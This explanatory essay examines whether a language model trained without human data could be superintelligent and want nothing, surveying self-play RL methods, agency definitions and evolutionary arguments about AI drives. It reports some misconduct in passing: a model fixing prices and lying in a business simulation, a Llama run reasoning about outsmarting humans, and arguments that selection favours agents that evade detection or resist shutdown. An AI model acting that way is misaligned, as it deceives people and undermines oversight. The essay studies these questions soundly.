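# Whether a language model trained without human data could be superintelligent and want nothing

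## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Much of the writing on the dangers of building one assumes that it would have goals and would protect itself to reach them. Several writers reject that assumption. They think animals evolved to want things, and that the language models behind today's chatbots and coding tools show traces of wanting only because they learned from text people wrote.

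A further claim is that a language model trained without human data could become superintelligent and still have no goals of its own. On this view, being intelligent does not make a system want things. Present models seem to want things because they imitate people, who do, and a model trained without human data would have nobody to imitate.

No single author appears to defend all of this. The argument joins three premises, and each could be true while the others are false:

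1. The wants that present models show come from human data.
2. Nothing else in training would supply wants.
3. What remains once the human data is gone could still be superintelligent.

Most people who support one premise reject or qualify another. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler attributes goal-directed behaviour in language models largely to patterns in their training data and does not expect a survival drive to arise by default. But he lists reinforcement learning among the ways a system could develop goals. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says that present systems want nothing beyond what people programmed into them, though he and his co-author Simon Friederich allow that natural selection among self-copying programs might change that.

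Silver and Sutton (2025) make the case for ability without human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, and that systems learning from their own experience can. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Silver has since founded a company to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing programs. But the systems that Silver and Sutton describe are far from wanting nothing, because they are agents that take long sequences of steps towards a specified goal, sometimes over months or years.

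Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, attribute much of AI assistants' behaviour to the human and fictional characters that models learn from text. They also note that networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without human games to copy, and they describe those networks as having acquired agency. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think that highly capable AI without goals is possible and propose a design for it. But they trace dangerous agency in present systems to two separate causes, imitation of humans and training on reward, and removing human text would address only the first.

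### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers start with random weights. In a stage called pretraining, they run the network on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and after each prediction they adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

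Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the result of pretraining to an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". Completing text well can require more than that phrase may suggest. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28: a network that continues it correctly must have learned how to multiply multi-digit numbers. They also describe a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Continuing the story well depends on keeping track of what each of them wants. Information about human wants therefore enters the network during pretraining, whether or not anyone intended it to.

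Pretraining produces a network called a base model. It continues documents of any kind, so if the document is a conversation with a helpful assistant, it writes the assistant's next reply. Developers then train it further, and much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them.

A language model's action can be a token, a longer passage, or a command to a tool. An episode is one attempt at a task. For example, the model reads a mathematics problem, writes out some reasoning and gives an answer. The attempt then receives a score, which may come from a person, a second network trained to predict people's ratings, or a program that checks the answer. If the model tries the same problem sixty-four times and gets the right answer in eight of them, the training algorithm makes the choices in those eight attempts somewhat more probable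 and those in the others less probable, then moves on to the next problem. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. In a language model, it is the network with its current weights.

Pretraining and RL adjust the same weights, but pretraining needs text that somebody wrote, because the correct next token comes from that text. A model trained without human data is conceivable because RL needs a score instead, and the rules of chess or a proof checker can produce one without human examples.

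The length of an episode also matters. Silver and Sutton observe that the usual chatbot carries little or nothing from one episode to the next and aims only at outcomes within the current one, such as answering the question. They want to replace these episodes with continuous streams of experience, in which a goal can lie far in the future. The reward is a quantity in the training procedure, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cautions that a system trained on it may not adopt it as a goal. Knowing what developers rewarded is therefore not enough to tell what a trained model pursues.

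### Agency comes in degrees

To test whether a machine wants anything, we need a definition of "wanting" that someone could check. The most useful definition is behavioural. A system has agency in this sense to the extent that it reliably steers towards some outcome and adjusts when something blocks the way, whether or not it feels anything.

Researchers have not settled on a definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent systems, does not choose one and instead uses a list of properties that a system can have to varying degrees, including that it "acts as if in the pursuit of a particular objective". Marks and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behaviour that brings about the preferred states. Three machines illustrate how much the weakest and strongest definitions differ.

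A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by turning on the heating when the room gets too cold. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) acknowledges that this makes it an agent under the traditional definition in AI, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not count it as one, on the grounds that a thermostat merely reacts and agency begins once a system selects and revises its behaviour around an aim. *Agents and Devices* (2018) gives a good reason why the case is hard to decide. One can describe the thermostat as a mechanism (if the room is too cold, start heating) or as a thing with a goal (keep the room close to the set temperature). The two descriptions are about equally simple, so describing it as having a goal has no advantage.

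*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if it learned that its actions now had different consequences. The thermostat fails this test. If the heater were rewired so that switching it on cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder.

Nobody could predict a chess program's moves by reading through its weights, but assuming that it is trying to win predicts them rather well. *Agents and Devices* makes the same point about AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Its policy network plays at a high level even without looking ahead, and the shortest useful description of it is "it wants to win at the game of go". Bengio and colleagues likewise count a network that proposes a chess move instantly as planning implicitly, and a program that searches a tree of moves as planning explicitly. Both kinds of program will find another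 line of attack if one is blocked.

The program has no moves outside the board. If the rules changed after training ended, a network with fixed weights would keep playing as before. For this reason, such a network does not in general qualify as an agent under the test in *Discovering Agents*. The training process that produced it does qualify, because training under the new rules would have produced a different player. On this account, simple agents get much of their direction from whatever made them, which matters for a claim about what training can and cannot put into a machine.

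A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. Asked to repair a fault, it searches the code, changes a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else, without anyone having listed the obstacles in advance. *AI Agents That Matter* treats a system as more agentic the more complex its environment, the less instruction it needs on how to reach its goal and the less supervision it requires. A coding agent is more agentic than a chess program by all three criteria. Much of this agency depends on what surrounds the model. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats the whole loop of model, memory and tools as the agent, so the same model could complete sentences in one product and run a software project in another.

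Inactivity is weak evidence that a system has no goals. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. In their account, agency depends on intelligence, available actions and goal-directedness, so a machine that does nothing may be short of any of the three.

### Four questions about wanting

People who disagree about whether machines want things are often answering different questions.

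To want something can mean to feel desire for it. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, remarks that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not play out of any human-like passion for chess. It still played to win. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that a computer only follows instructions, and that goal-oriented behaviour in an AI is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". A reader replied beneath the post that if brains compute too, computation can evidently produce things that at least appear to have desires. Fortnow and the reader could agree on everything the machine will do and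 still disagree about whether it feels desire.

Does it act towards outcomes? This is agency in the behavioural sense, and a chess program and a coding agent both have some.

One test of whether a system wants something is whether it pursues goals beyond the task people gave it. A chess program does not look for opponents, and Drexler notes that training a system to win a game is not training it to want to play. Other cases are less clear. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which the model Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The model chose these methods itself, but used them to pursue the goal it had been given. Whether it exceeded the task depends on whether the task included the limits a decent employee would have assumed.

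Self-preservation doesn't require much intelligence, since a few lines of code can restart a program whenever somebody closes it. It also isn't obvious that a system must seek to preserve itself in order to pursue goals capably. People who worry about self-preservation in AI usually have in mind a drive, meaning a standing tendency to seek something, such as survival or resources, across many different situations. Boudry answers the question in his title with "nothing much". He denies that machines have drives of this sort, but he doesn't deny that they can pursue a narrow target.

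"Wants nothing" can mean that a system has no drives of its own or that it pursues no outcomes at all. A superintelligence that proved theorems on request and then stopped would want nothing in the first sense but not in the second.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and where either might come from

A hungry woman walks to the shop for onions because she wants a hot meal. The meal is her final goal, an outcome she pursues for its own sake. Getting to the shop is an instrumental goal, one she pursues because it helps her reach another goal. If a neighbour brings her a stew, she still wants the meal but no longer has a reason to go to the shop.

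The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book extends the hot meal example by pointing out that evolution could have given humans a single desire, for descendants, and left them to seek food only as a means to that. Instead, it gave them a separate desire for food. The same outcome can therefore be an instrumental goal for one creature and a final goal for another, and someone who only watches them eat won't see the difference.

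A machine that resists being switched off might likewise have a drive to survive, or it might only be trying to finish a job. Staying switched on would be useful for many different final goals, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.

According to published arguments, a machine might get wants from four sources. One is human text, which training without human data excludes by definition, so the claim depends on whether the other three would still give the model wants.

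1. Natural selection shaped living things around survival and reproduction, and could in principle act on programs that copy themselves and compete.
2. Human text is full of people pursuing ends, and a model that learns to continue it learns how such people behave.
3. Reward training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a high score, with or without human examples.
4. Instrumental reasoning can lead a system that already has some goal to adopt further ones, such as acquiring resources, because they would help.

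## How far a model can be trained without human data

Developers who train a model "without human data" leave out different things. Human data means records of what people wrote or did, such as web pages, worked solutions or the moves of chess masters. The rules of chess, the Python language and every decision about what to reward also come from people, but they don't count as human data because a system that learns by playing chess or running programs is not copying anyone.

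In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason without human-written solutions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also left out human-written problems by having the model generate its own. R-Zero also has the model generate its own problems, but scores answers differently. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without any human examples.

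| What developers leave out | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A base model pretrained on human text, the problems, the correct answers |
| Solutions and problems | Absolute Zero, R-Zero | A base model pretrained on human text, instructions for setting problems, a way to score answers |
| All examples of human behaviour | AlphaZero | The rules of the game, a reward for winning |

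For a superintelligence to want nothing because it had nobody to imitate, it would have to learn without human data, as AlphaZero did. The language models with "zero" in their names start from a base model that has already learned from human text.

### A model that sets its own problems

Developers had usually taught a base model to reason by first training it on worked solutions written by people or by a stronger model. DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The model wrote its own reasoning, and a program checked its answers to determine the reward. People still supplied the problems and the correct answers.

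Zhao and colleagues wanted to remove people from that step too. Good problems are expensive to collect, and a system more intelligent than its teachers might learn little from the problems they could think of. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner practises on small Python programs. A program, an input and the resulting output make a set of three, and hiding any one of them creates a problem. Training repeats the following steps:

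1. The model reads an instruction to write a program and an input for it. The instruction includes a few of the model's earlier problems and asks for something different.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model tries to solve the problem. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
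4. Python checks the answer.
5. The training algorithm computes one reward for setting the problem and another for solving it, and uses both to adjust the model's weights.

In one published example, the model had written a function that searches a list for neighbouring numbers that add up to a target. It then had to find an input for which the function returns 1. It tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but working through the function step by step showed that this failed. After several more attempts, it found the list [2, −1, 1] with the same target. This differed from the input it had used when setting the problem, but it counted as correct because the function returned 1.

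The objective is to find the weights θ that make the following average as large as possible:

J(θ) = average of (r_propose + λ × r_solve)

Here r_propose is the reward for setting a problem, r_solve is the reward for solving it, and λ sets how much solving counts relative to setting. The basic solving reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the full reward also subtracts points for wrong or badly formatted responses.

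To score a problem, the system has the model attempt it several times and records the share of attempts that succeed, s. The reward for setting the problem is then:

- r_propose = 0 if s is 0 or 1
- r_propose = 1 − s otherwise

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. If two succeed, the success rate s is 0.25 and the problem scores 0.75. The problem scores 0 if all eight succeed, because it was too easy, or if none does, because the model has no success to learn from. The highest possible score is 0.875, for a problem the model solves once. The model therefore scores highest by setting problems that it can only just solve.

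Zhao and colleagues gave the system one starting program, a function that returns its input, and they note that the base model could have started without it. But the first line of their algorithm lists a "pretrained base LLM" as a requirement, so the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the reinforcement learning stage.

### How much the base model contributes

The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The average score of the seven-billion-weight version specialised for code rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model had scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though this training used only programs.

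These gains are substantial for a method that needs no collected problems, but they depended on what the base model could already do. The code-specialised models gained 5.7 points with three billion weights, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with fourteen billion. Llama 3.1, a Meta model that started with much lower scores, gained only 3.2 points and finished below a version trained on human-made problems.

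The base model's pretraining also mattered. In mathematics, the ordinary seven-billion-parameter Qwen model started 3.6 points ahead of the code-specialised one and finished 0.7 points behind it. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems and never to set them, its overall score was just 1.4 points lower. The base model could evidently already write useful programming problems, an ability it must have got from pretraining.

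While designing a problem during the Llama run, the model wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment", reported several instances of worrying reasoning from the same model and concluded that training on self-set problems still needs oversight.

It is hard to tell why Llama wrote the passage. It had been told to write a difficult "I.Q. test" for a "test subject", and its reward was higher when the solver usually failed. It had also learned from human writing, in which machines that outsmart people are a familiar theme. Any or all of these could have produced the passage. Repeating the run with a model that had never learned from human text would help separate the explanations, but such a model couldn't read the instruction.

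### Extending the method beyond programs

A Python interpreter can check programs but not most other work. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero has a model answer the same question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. This needs no outside checker, but if six attempts out of ten make the same mistake, training rewards that mistake.

Voting also doesn't help with essays or advice, which have no single correct answer. J-Zero (Chu et al., August 2026) adds a third network, the Judge, to the one that sets tasks and the solver that attempts them. The Judge scores each response. Chu and colleagues train the Judge too, because a fixed one would stop being useful once the solver had learned every distinction it could make.

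J-Zero needs pairs of responses in which one is probably better, and these have to be found without asking a person or relying on the Judge's own opinion. Some pairs are based on the assumption that the network trained to answer tasks will answer better than the network trained to set them. Others compare an answer written in one go with one made by splitting the task into smaller parts and combining the answers, which is assumed to be better. J-Zero beat earlier self-play methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two.

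J-Zero clearly depends on human data from before its "zero data" stage. The networks that set and attempt tasks start as Qwen3 base models. The Judge starts as an existing reward model built on Llama, so it has already been trained to score some responses as better than others.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) uses longer tasks in simulated environments, such as moving objects around a household or operating a set of apps. Because it is hard to tell which tasks are possible in an environment without exploring it, one model explores first, carries out a task and saves the environment's final state. A second model then receives a description of the task and succeeds if it reaches the same state.

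The first model can also save intermediate states so that the second model can receive partial credit. If the first model marks four subtasks and the second completes three but fails the whole task, the second receives 0.75 rather than zero. The first model's reward for difficulty is highest when the second succeeds half the time, whereas Absolute Zero favours problems that the solver rarely gets right. On AppWorld, the environment made of apps, Explorer-Zero completed 59.67 per cent of tasks, compared with 62.65 per cent for reinforcement learning on human-written tasks.

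That gap is small, so human-written tasks may soon matter little for this kind of training. But the environment still depends on human work. Liu and colleagues cite a report that AppWorld's creators spent five months of human effort generating its data. Explorer-Zero's tasks are also written in natural language, which its models can read because of their pretraining.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

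If reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacked, further training might take it far beyond what it first learned from human text. If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's abilities more reliable, superhuman ability by this route would depend heavily on what people had already written.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average will usually look incapable of it on a single try, but it has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

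The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made successful reasoning more frequent without making new kinds of reasoning possible, and that it had left the models unable to find some solutions they could find before.

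Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The base models could therefore solve these problems by reasoning, though they rarely did.

Andrew Zhao, who led the work on Absolute Zero, is also an author of this paper. The Absolute Zero results don't answer the paper's objection, because Zhao and colleagues scored one answer per problem, and both sides agree that reinforcement learning improves that score.

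*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why ordinary training might stay within the base model's limits. A common algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. The algorithm then has no better attempt to strengthen, so the model cannot learn from the problems that would extend its abilities.

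Their own experiments fit this explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. When they gave the models a teacher's worked reasoning for about twenty hard problems in each of three rounds, and followed this with reinforcement learning, the share rose 9.8 points above that of the base models. Training can therefore push a model past its earlier limits, but in this case it did so with outside help.

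*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives better evidence that a model can gain new ability without a teacher. It tracks individual problems through training, not just the total number solved. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the total fell and hid the gains. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest group of problems, the total rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from training too long on problems the model could already solve.

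Studies of the networks' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports thirteen internal features connected with reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning but clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed models' outputs but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The studies measured different things, so both could be right.

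Part of the dispute is about what should count as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until a model can chain them into solutions that the base model never reached. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 90 per cent, it will complete all ten about a third of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice only the trained model can solve the whole problem.

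A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports a consensus that training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may, under some conditions, produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. That seems the fairest reading of these experiments. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They thought larger training runs and longer interaction with an environment might do better, and pointed to Go, where reinforcement learning does discover new strategies.

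### Training with no human text

AlphaZero learns to play board games without examples of human play. Its neural network starts with random weights, and the system receives only the rules of a game. It then plays against itself. For each position, the network estimates which moves are promising and which side is likely to win. A search program uses those estimates to look ahead and chooses a move that is usually better than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search program's choices and its forecasts closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats until the program plays chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

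This works from a random start because somebody wins most games, even between two terrible players, so the algorithm has winning moves to strengthen. But a language model with random weights, choosing among 50,000 tokens at random, would have only about a one in 10^47 chance of writing a particular ten-token answer. Every attempt would fail and, as Cai and colleagues' argument implies, the model would learn nothing. Pretraining on human text solves this problem by making the first successes common enough to reward.

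Formal mathematics may be an exception, because a proof checker can supply simple goals as well as hard ones. Zhao and colleagues mention Minimo, a system in which one agent proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them. In principle, such a pair could start with axioms and trivial statements and work up from there without reading any human proofs.

Some researchers have tried to replace human text in pretraining itself. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of cells that change step by step. Each cell has one of ten values, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its neighbours. A different small network with random weights sets the rule for each grid. The researchers turned each grid's successive states into tokens and trained a model to predict the next token. To predict well, the model had to work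 out the grid's rule from its earlier states.

The grids contain only patterns, with no people, facts or purposes. The models were trained on 164 million tokens of them and then pretrained on human text as usual. They predicted text up to 6 per cent better, as measured by perplexity, and learned up to 1.6 times faster. Lee and colleagues suggest that much of the value of text lies in its structure rather than its meaning. They hope eventually to do all pretraining on synthetic data and then use a small, carefully chosen collection of human writing "to acquire semantics".

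Later results are less encouraging. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that used the same total computing. Using part of it on synthetic data never beat using all of it on human text, even when the models had only 100 million tokens of text and had to train on them repeatedly. The researchers first reproduced a 5.4 per cent gain from the cellular automata, but it disappeared when they changed how they set the model's random starting weights. The models also forgot what they had learned from the synthetic data once training on human text began.

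Stern and colleagues' largest model was small, at 881 million weights, and they don't rule out other uses of synthetic data. But both groups tested whether synthetic data helps a model that is later trained on human text, and neither produced a model that could use language without that training.

### The era of experience and Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company is the closest project to the one described in the claim. Silver helped to create AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and later worked on Google's Gemini language models. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for learning from experience in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect experience eventually to provide far more training data than people have. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes the role of world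 models in Silver's plan. A world model is an internal simulation that lets an agent predict the results of its actions.

Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to Kahn. Four of the six senior people who joined later that year had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. The company will train its systems on Google's cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

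The clearest public descriptions of the plan come from investors, who have reason to make it sound exciting. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin promise "No pre-training. No imitation." They describe an agent that learns endlessly from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* says the system should discover all knowledge for itself and eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics.

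If this succeeded, it would be strong evidence that superintelligence doesn't require human data, but not that it can do without goals, because Silver isn't trying to build a system without them. His profile at Christ's College, Cambridge, where he studied, describes his work as "building superintelligent agents using reinforcement learning". The agents in his paper with Sutton also pursue goals. Citing Ineffable Intelligence in support of the whole claim would require a separate argument that its agents could give up their goals and keep their abilities.

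### Whether the result would be a language model

It isn't clear that a system trained entirely without human text would be a language model. The networks that Lee and colleagues trained on cellular automata had the same design as a language model and also learned by predicting the next token. But until they were trained on text, their tokens stood for small patches of a grid. One could call such a network a language model because of its design, but it couldn't read or answer a question.

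Agents in a simulation might invent a language to cooperate, which may be what Index Ventures has in mind, but that language wouldn't be English. The English word for bread is an accident of history, so even a superintelligent system couldn't work it out from physics or mathematics. To talk to people, the system would have to read their writing or converse with them. Either would give it human data, including plenty of evidence about what people want. "Without human data" would then describe only the earlier part of its training.

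Learning about the outside world raises a similar difficulty. AlphaZero's simulation of chess was complete because the rules fully define the game, but a simulation of the physical world contains only what its designers knew and chose to include. Sutton himself doubts that simulations can be enough. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned.

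A system could make those corrections with cameras, robots and laboratory experiments, none of which requires human text. This would be much slower than playing millions of simulated games, because a chemical reaction or a growing plant can't be sped up the way a simulation can. Connecting the system to the internet would be faster. Zhao and colleagues suggest the web as a possible training environment, but much of what the system found there would be human writing.

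Whether a system needs human data depends on what it is for. A machine that proves theorems from axioms doesn't need to know about bread, plants or people, and it might become superhuman at this task without reading any human text. A superintelligence, as defined here, would also have to surpass the best historians and lawyers, which it couldn't do without reading what people wrote.

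## Where wanting comes from in living things, and whether machine training supplies it

Every creature known to want things is a product of natural selection, and no language model has an ancestry of that kind. Many people conclude that machines will have no drives unless somebody builds them in. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

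1. Animals have survival instincts, and some have an urge to dominate, because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them.
2. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply the goals.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore, AI systems have no survival instinct or urge to dominate, and their intelligence will serve whatever goals people set.

In support of the second premise, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They also point out that intelligent animals differ in how much they seek dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

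This is reasonable evidence about dominance but weak evidence about survival, because all these animals look for food and avoid danger. Every intelligent animal evolved, so we have no biological example of intelligence that arose without natural selection.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, which establish only that AI systems lack one known cause of drives. A different cause can produce the same result, as cameras form images even though they didn't evolve as eyes did. To conclude that AI systems lack drives, we would also have to know that nothing else in their making produces any. That is the second premise of the claim about models trained without human data, and it needs its own defence.

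Even if the argument worked, it would rule out drives but not the pursuit of goals. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and they expect people to provide the goal.

### What evolution selects and what training selects

Drexler's essay for AI Prospects makes a more detailed case by comparing what evolution preserves with what machine learning preserves. He uses the term "creature frame" for the expectation that an intelligent machine will behave like an animal, have its own goals and resist restraint. He prefers a "resource frame", in which AI is a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct.

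Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before it can breed passes on no genes, however good its eyesight or memory. DNA has been copied physically in an unbroken chain, so every ancestor of every living animal survived long enough to reproduce. Animals have their mental abilities because those abilities helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or came along with something that did.

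Machine learning selects parts of a system. The training algorithm keeps weights that reduce errors on a task. Researchers keep network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that produce useful systems and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. Neither process normally scores a system on whether it continues to exist.

A training algorithm also uses a network's errors to improve it, whereas an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to later generations. Useful designs can spread between unrelated AI systems, because one laboratory can adopt another's design as soon as it is published. Bats had to evolve wings independently of birds.

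Drexler lists five features that organisms need and AI systems can do without:

| Feature | Why organisms need it | Why it is optional for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A species dies out without it | People can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Growth, healing and learning depend on it | Developers can update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | People can start a copy when they need one |
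| Acting on the world | An organism must act to survive | A system can persist without acting, and respond without starting anything |
| Goal-directedness | All of an organism's abilities serve its fitness | A system can learn patterns of pursuing goals without having goals of its own |

An AI system might get the benefit of continuity, one of these features, without the drive for self-preservation that accompanies it in animals. Many copies of a deployed system can pool what they learn, so knowledge accumulates even though no copy lasts. A copy that tried to preserve itself would not improve this process.

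Drexler expects training to produce "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. He accepts that a system can acquire more agency than this through reinforcement learning, imitation of people or a design that keeps a goal active. But he calls the result "contingent agency", because it depends on choices developers could change. An animal's drive to survive is different because the whole animal is organised around it.

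Agents may have lasting memories, long projects and permission to act without asking even though these features are optional, because companies have commercial reasons to provide them. Training can also select for persistence when the task requires it. In a video game where the character's death ends the scoring, training on the score teaches the network to keep the character alive, without human players to imitate or ancestors that survived. This is very different from a network protecting its own weights, but it is a form of self-preserving behaviour that nobody wrote into the program.

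Drexler's conclusion allows for such cases. He argues that he needs to show only one way to build capable systems that stay under control, while people who consider capable AI inherently dangerous must show that dangerous autonomy arises in every sufficiently capable system. If he is right, a superintelligence without drives of its own is possible, but leaving out human data wouldn't necessarily produce one.

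### Natural selection among AI systems

Some researchers deny that AI will escape natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that competition between companies and between countries will bring it about. He uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ. AI agents can have different goals, knowledge and planning abilities, and companies, armies and private users will want different kinds.
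2. **Retention.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, and even when they train one from scratch they reuse successful designs, data and training environments.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. People copy, buy and imitate the systems that work best.

These conditions don't require DNA or biological reproduction. Nor does the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exact, the equation reduces to:

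change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is an individual's value for the trait and w is the number of copies that individual leaves. Their covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

In a hypothetical population of a hundred AI agents, half ask permission before taking risks (z = 0) and half don't (z = 1). Customers find the second kind more convenient, so each agent that doesn't ask leaves three copies, while each agent that asks leaves one. The covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 2, so the share of agents that don't ask rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent, even if no agent wants to spread.

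Hendrycks expects competition to favour unscrupulous agents in much this way. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime would benefit it. An agent that only appears useful may also spread, because people adopt products based on how useful they seem.

He calls such agents "selfish" because of how they behave, regardless of what they intend. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. This behavior evolved because flukes that do it leave more offspring, not because they bear the ant any malice.

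If Hendrycks is right, training without human data offers no protection, because the three conditions don't depend on what a system learned from. Rival companies could sell superhuman theorem provers trained without human proofs. The provers would still meet the conditions, because they would differ from one another, resemble earlier versions and sell in different numbers.

Part of Hendrycks's account, however, doesn't depend on selection. He expects many agents to protect themselves because they can't achieve their goals if they stop functioning. This instrumental reasoning could apply to a single system with no competitors. Natural selection would produce self-preservation only if agents that protect themselves left more copies than agents that don't, which depends on who decides what gets copied.

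### Domestication and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But those conditions don't determine which trait will spread. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. If customers in the example above preferred agents that ask permission, and those agents left three copies each while the others left one, the share of agents that don't ask would fall from 50 to 25 per cent.

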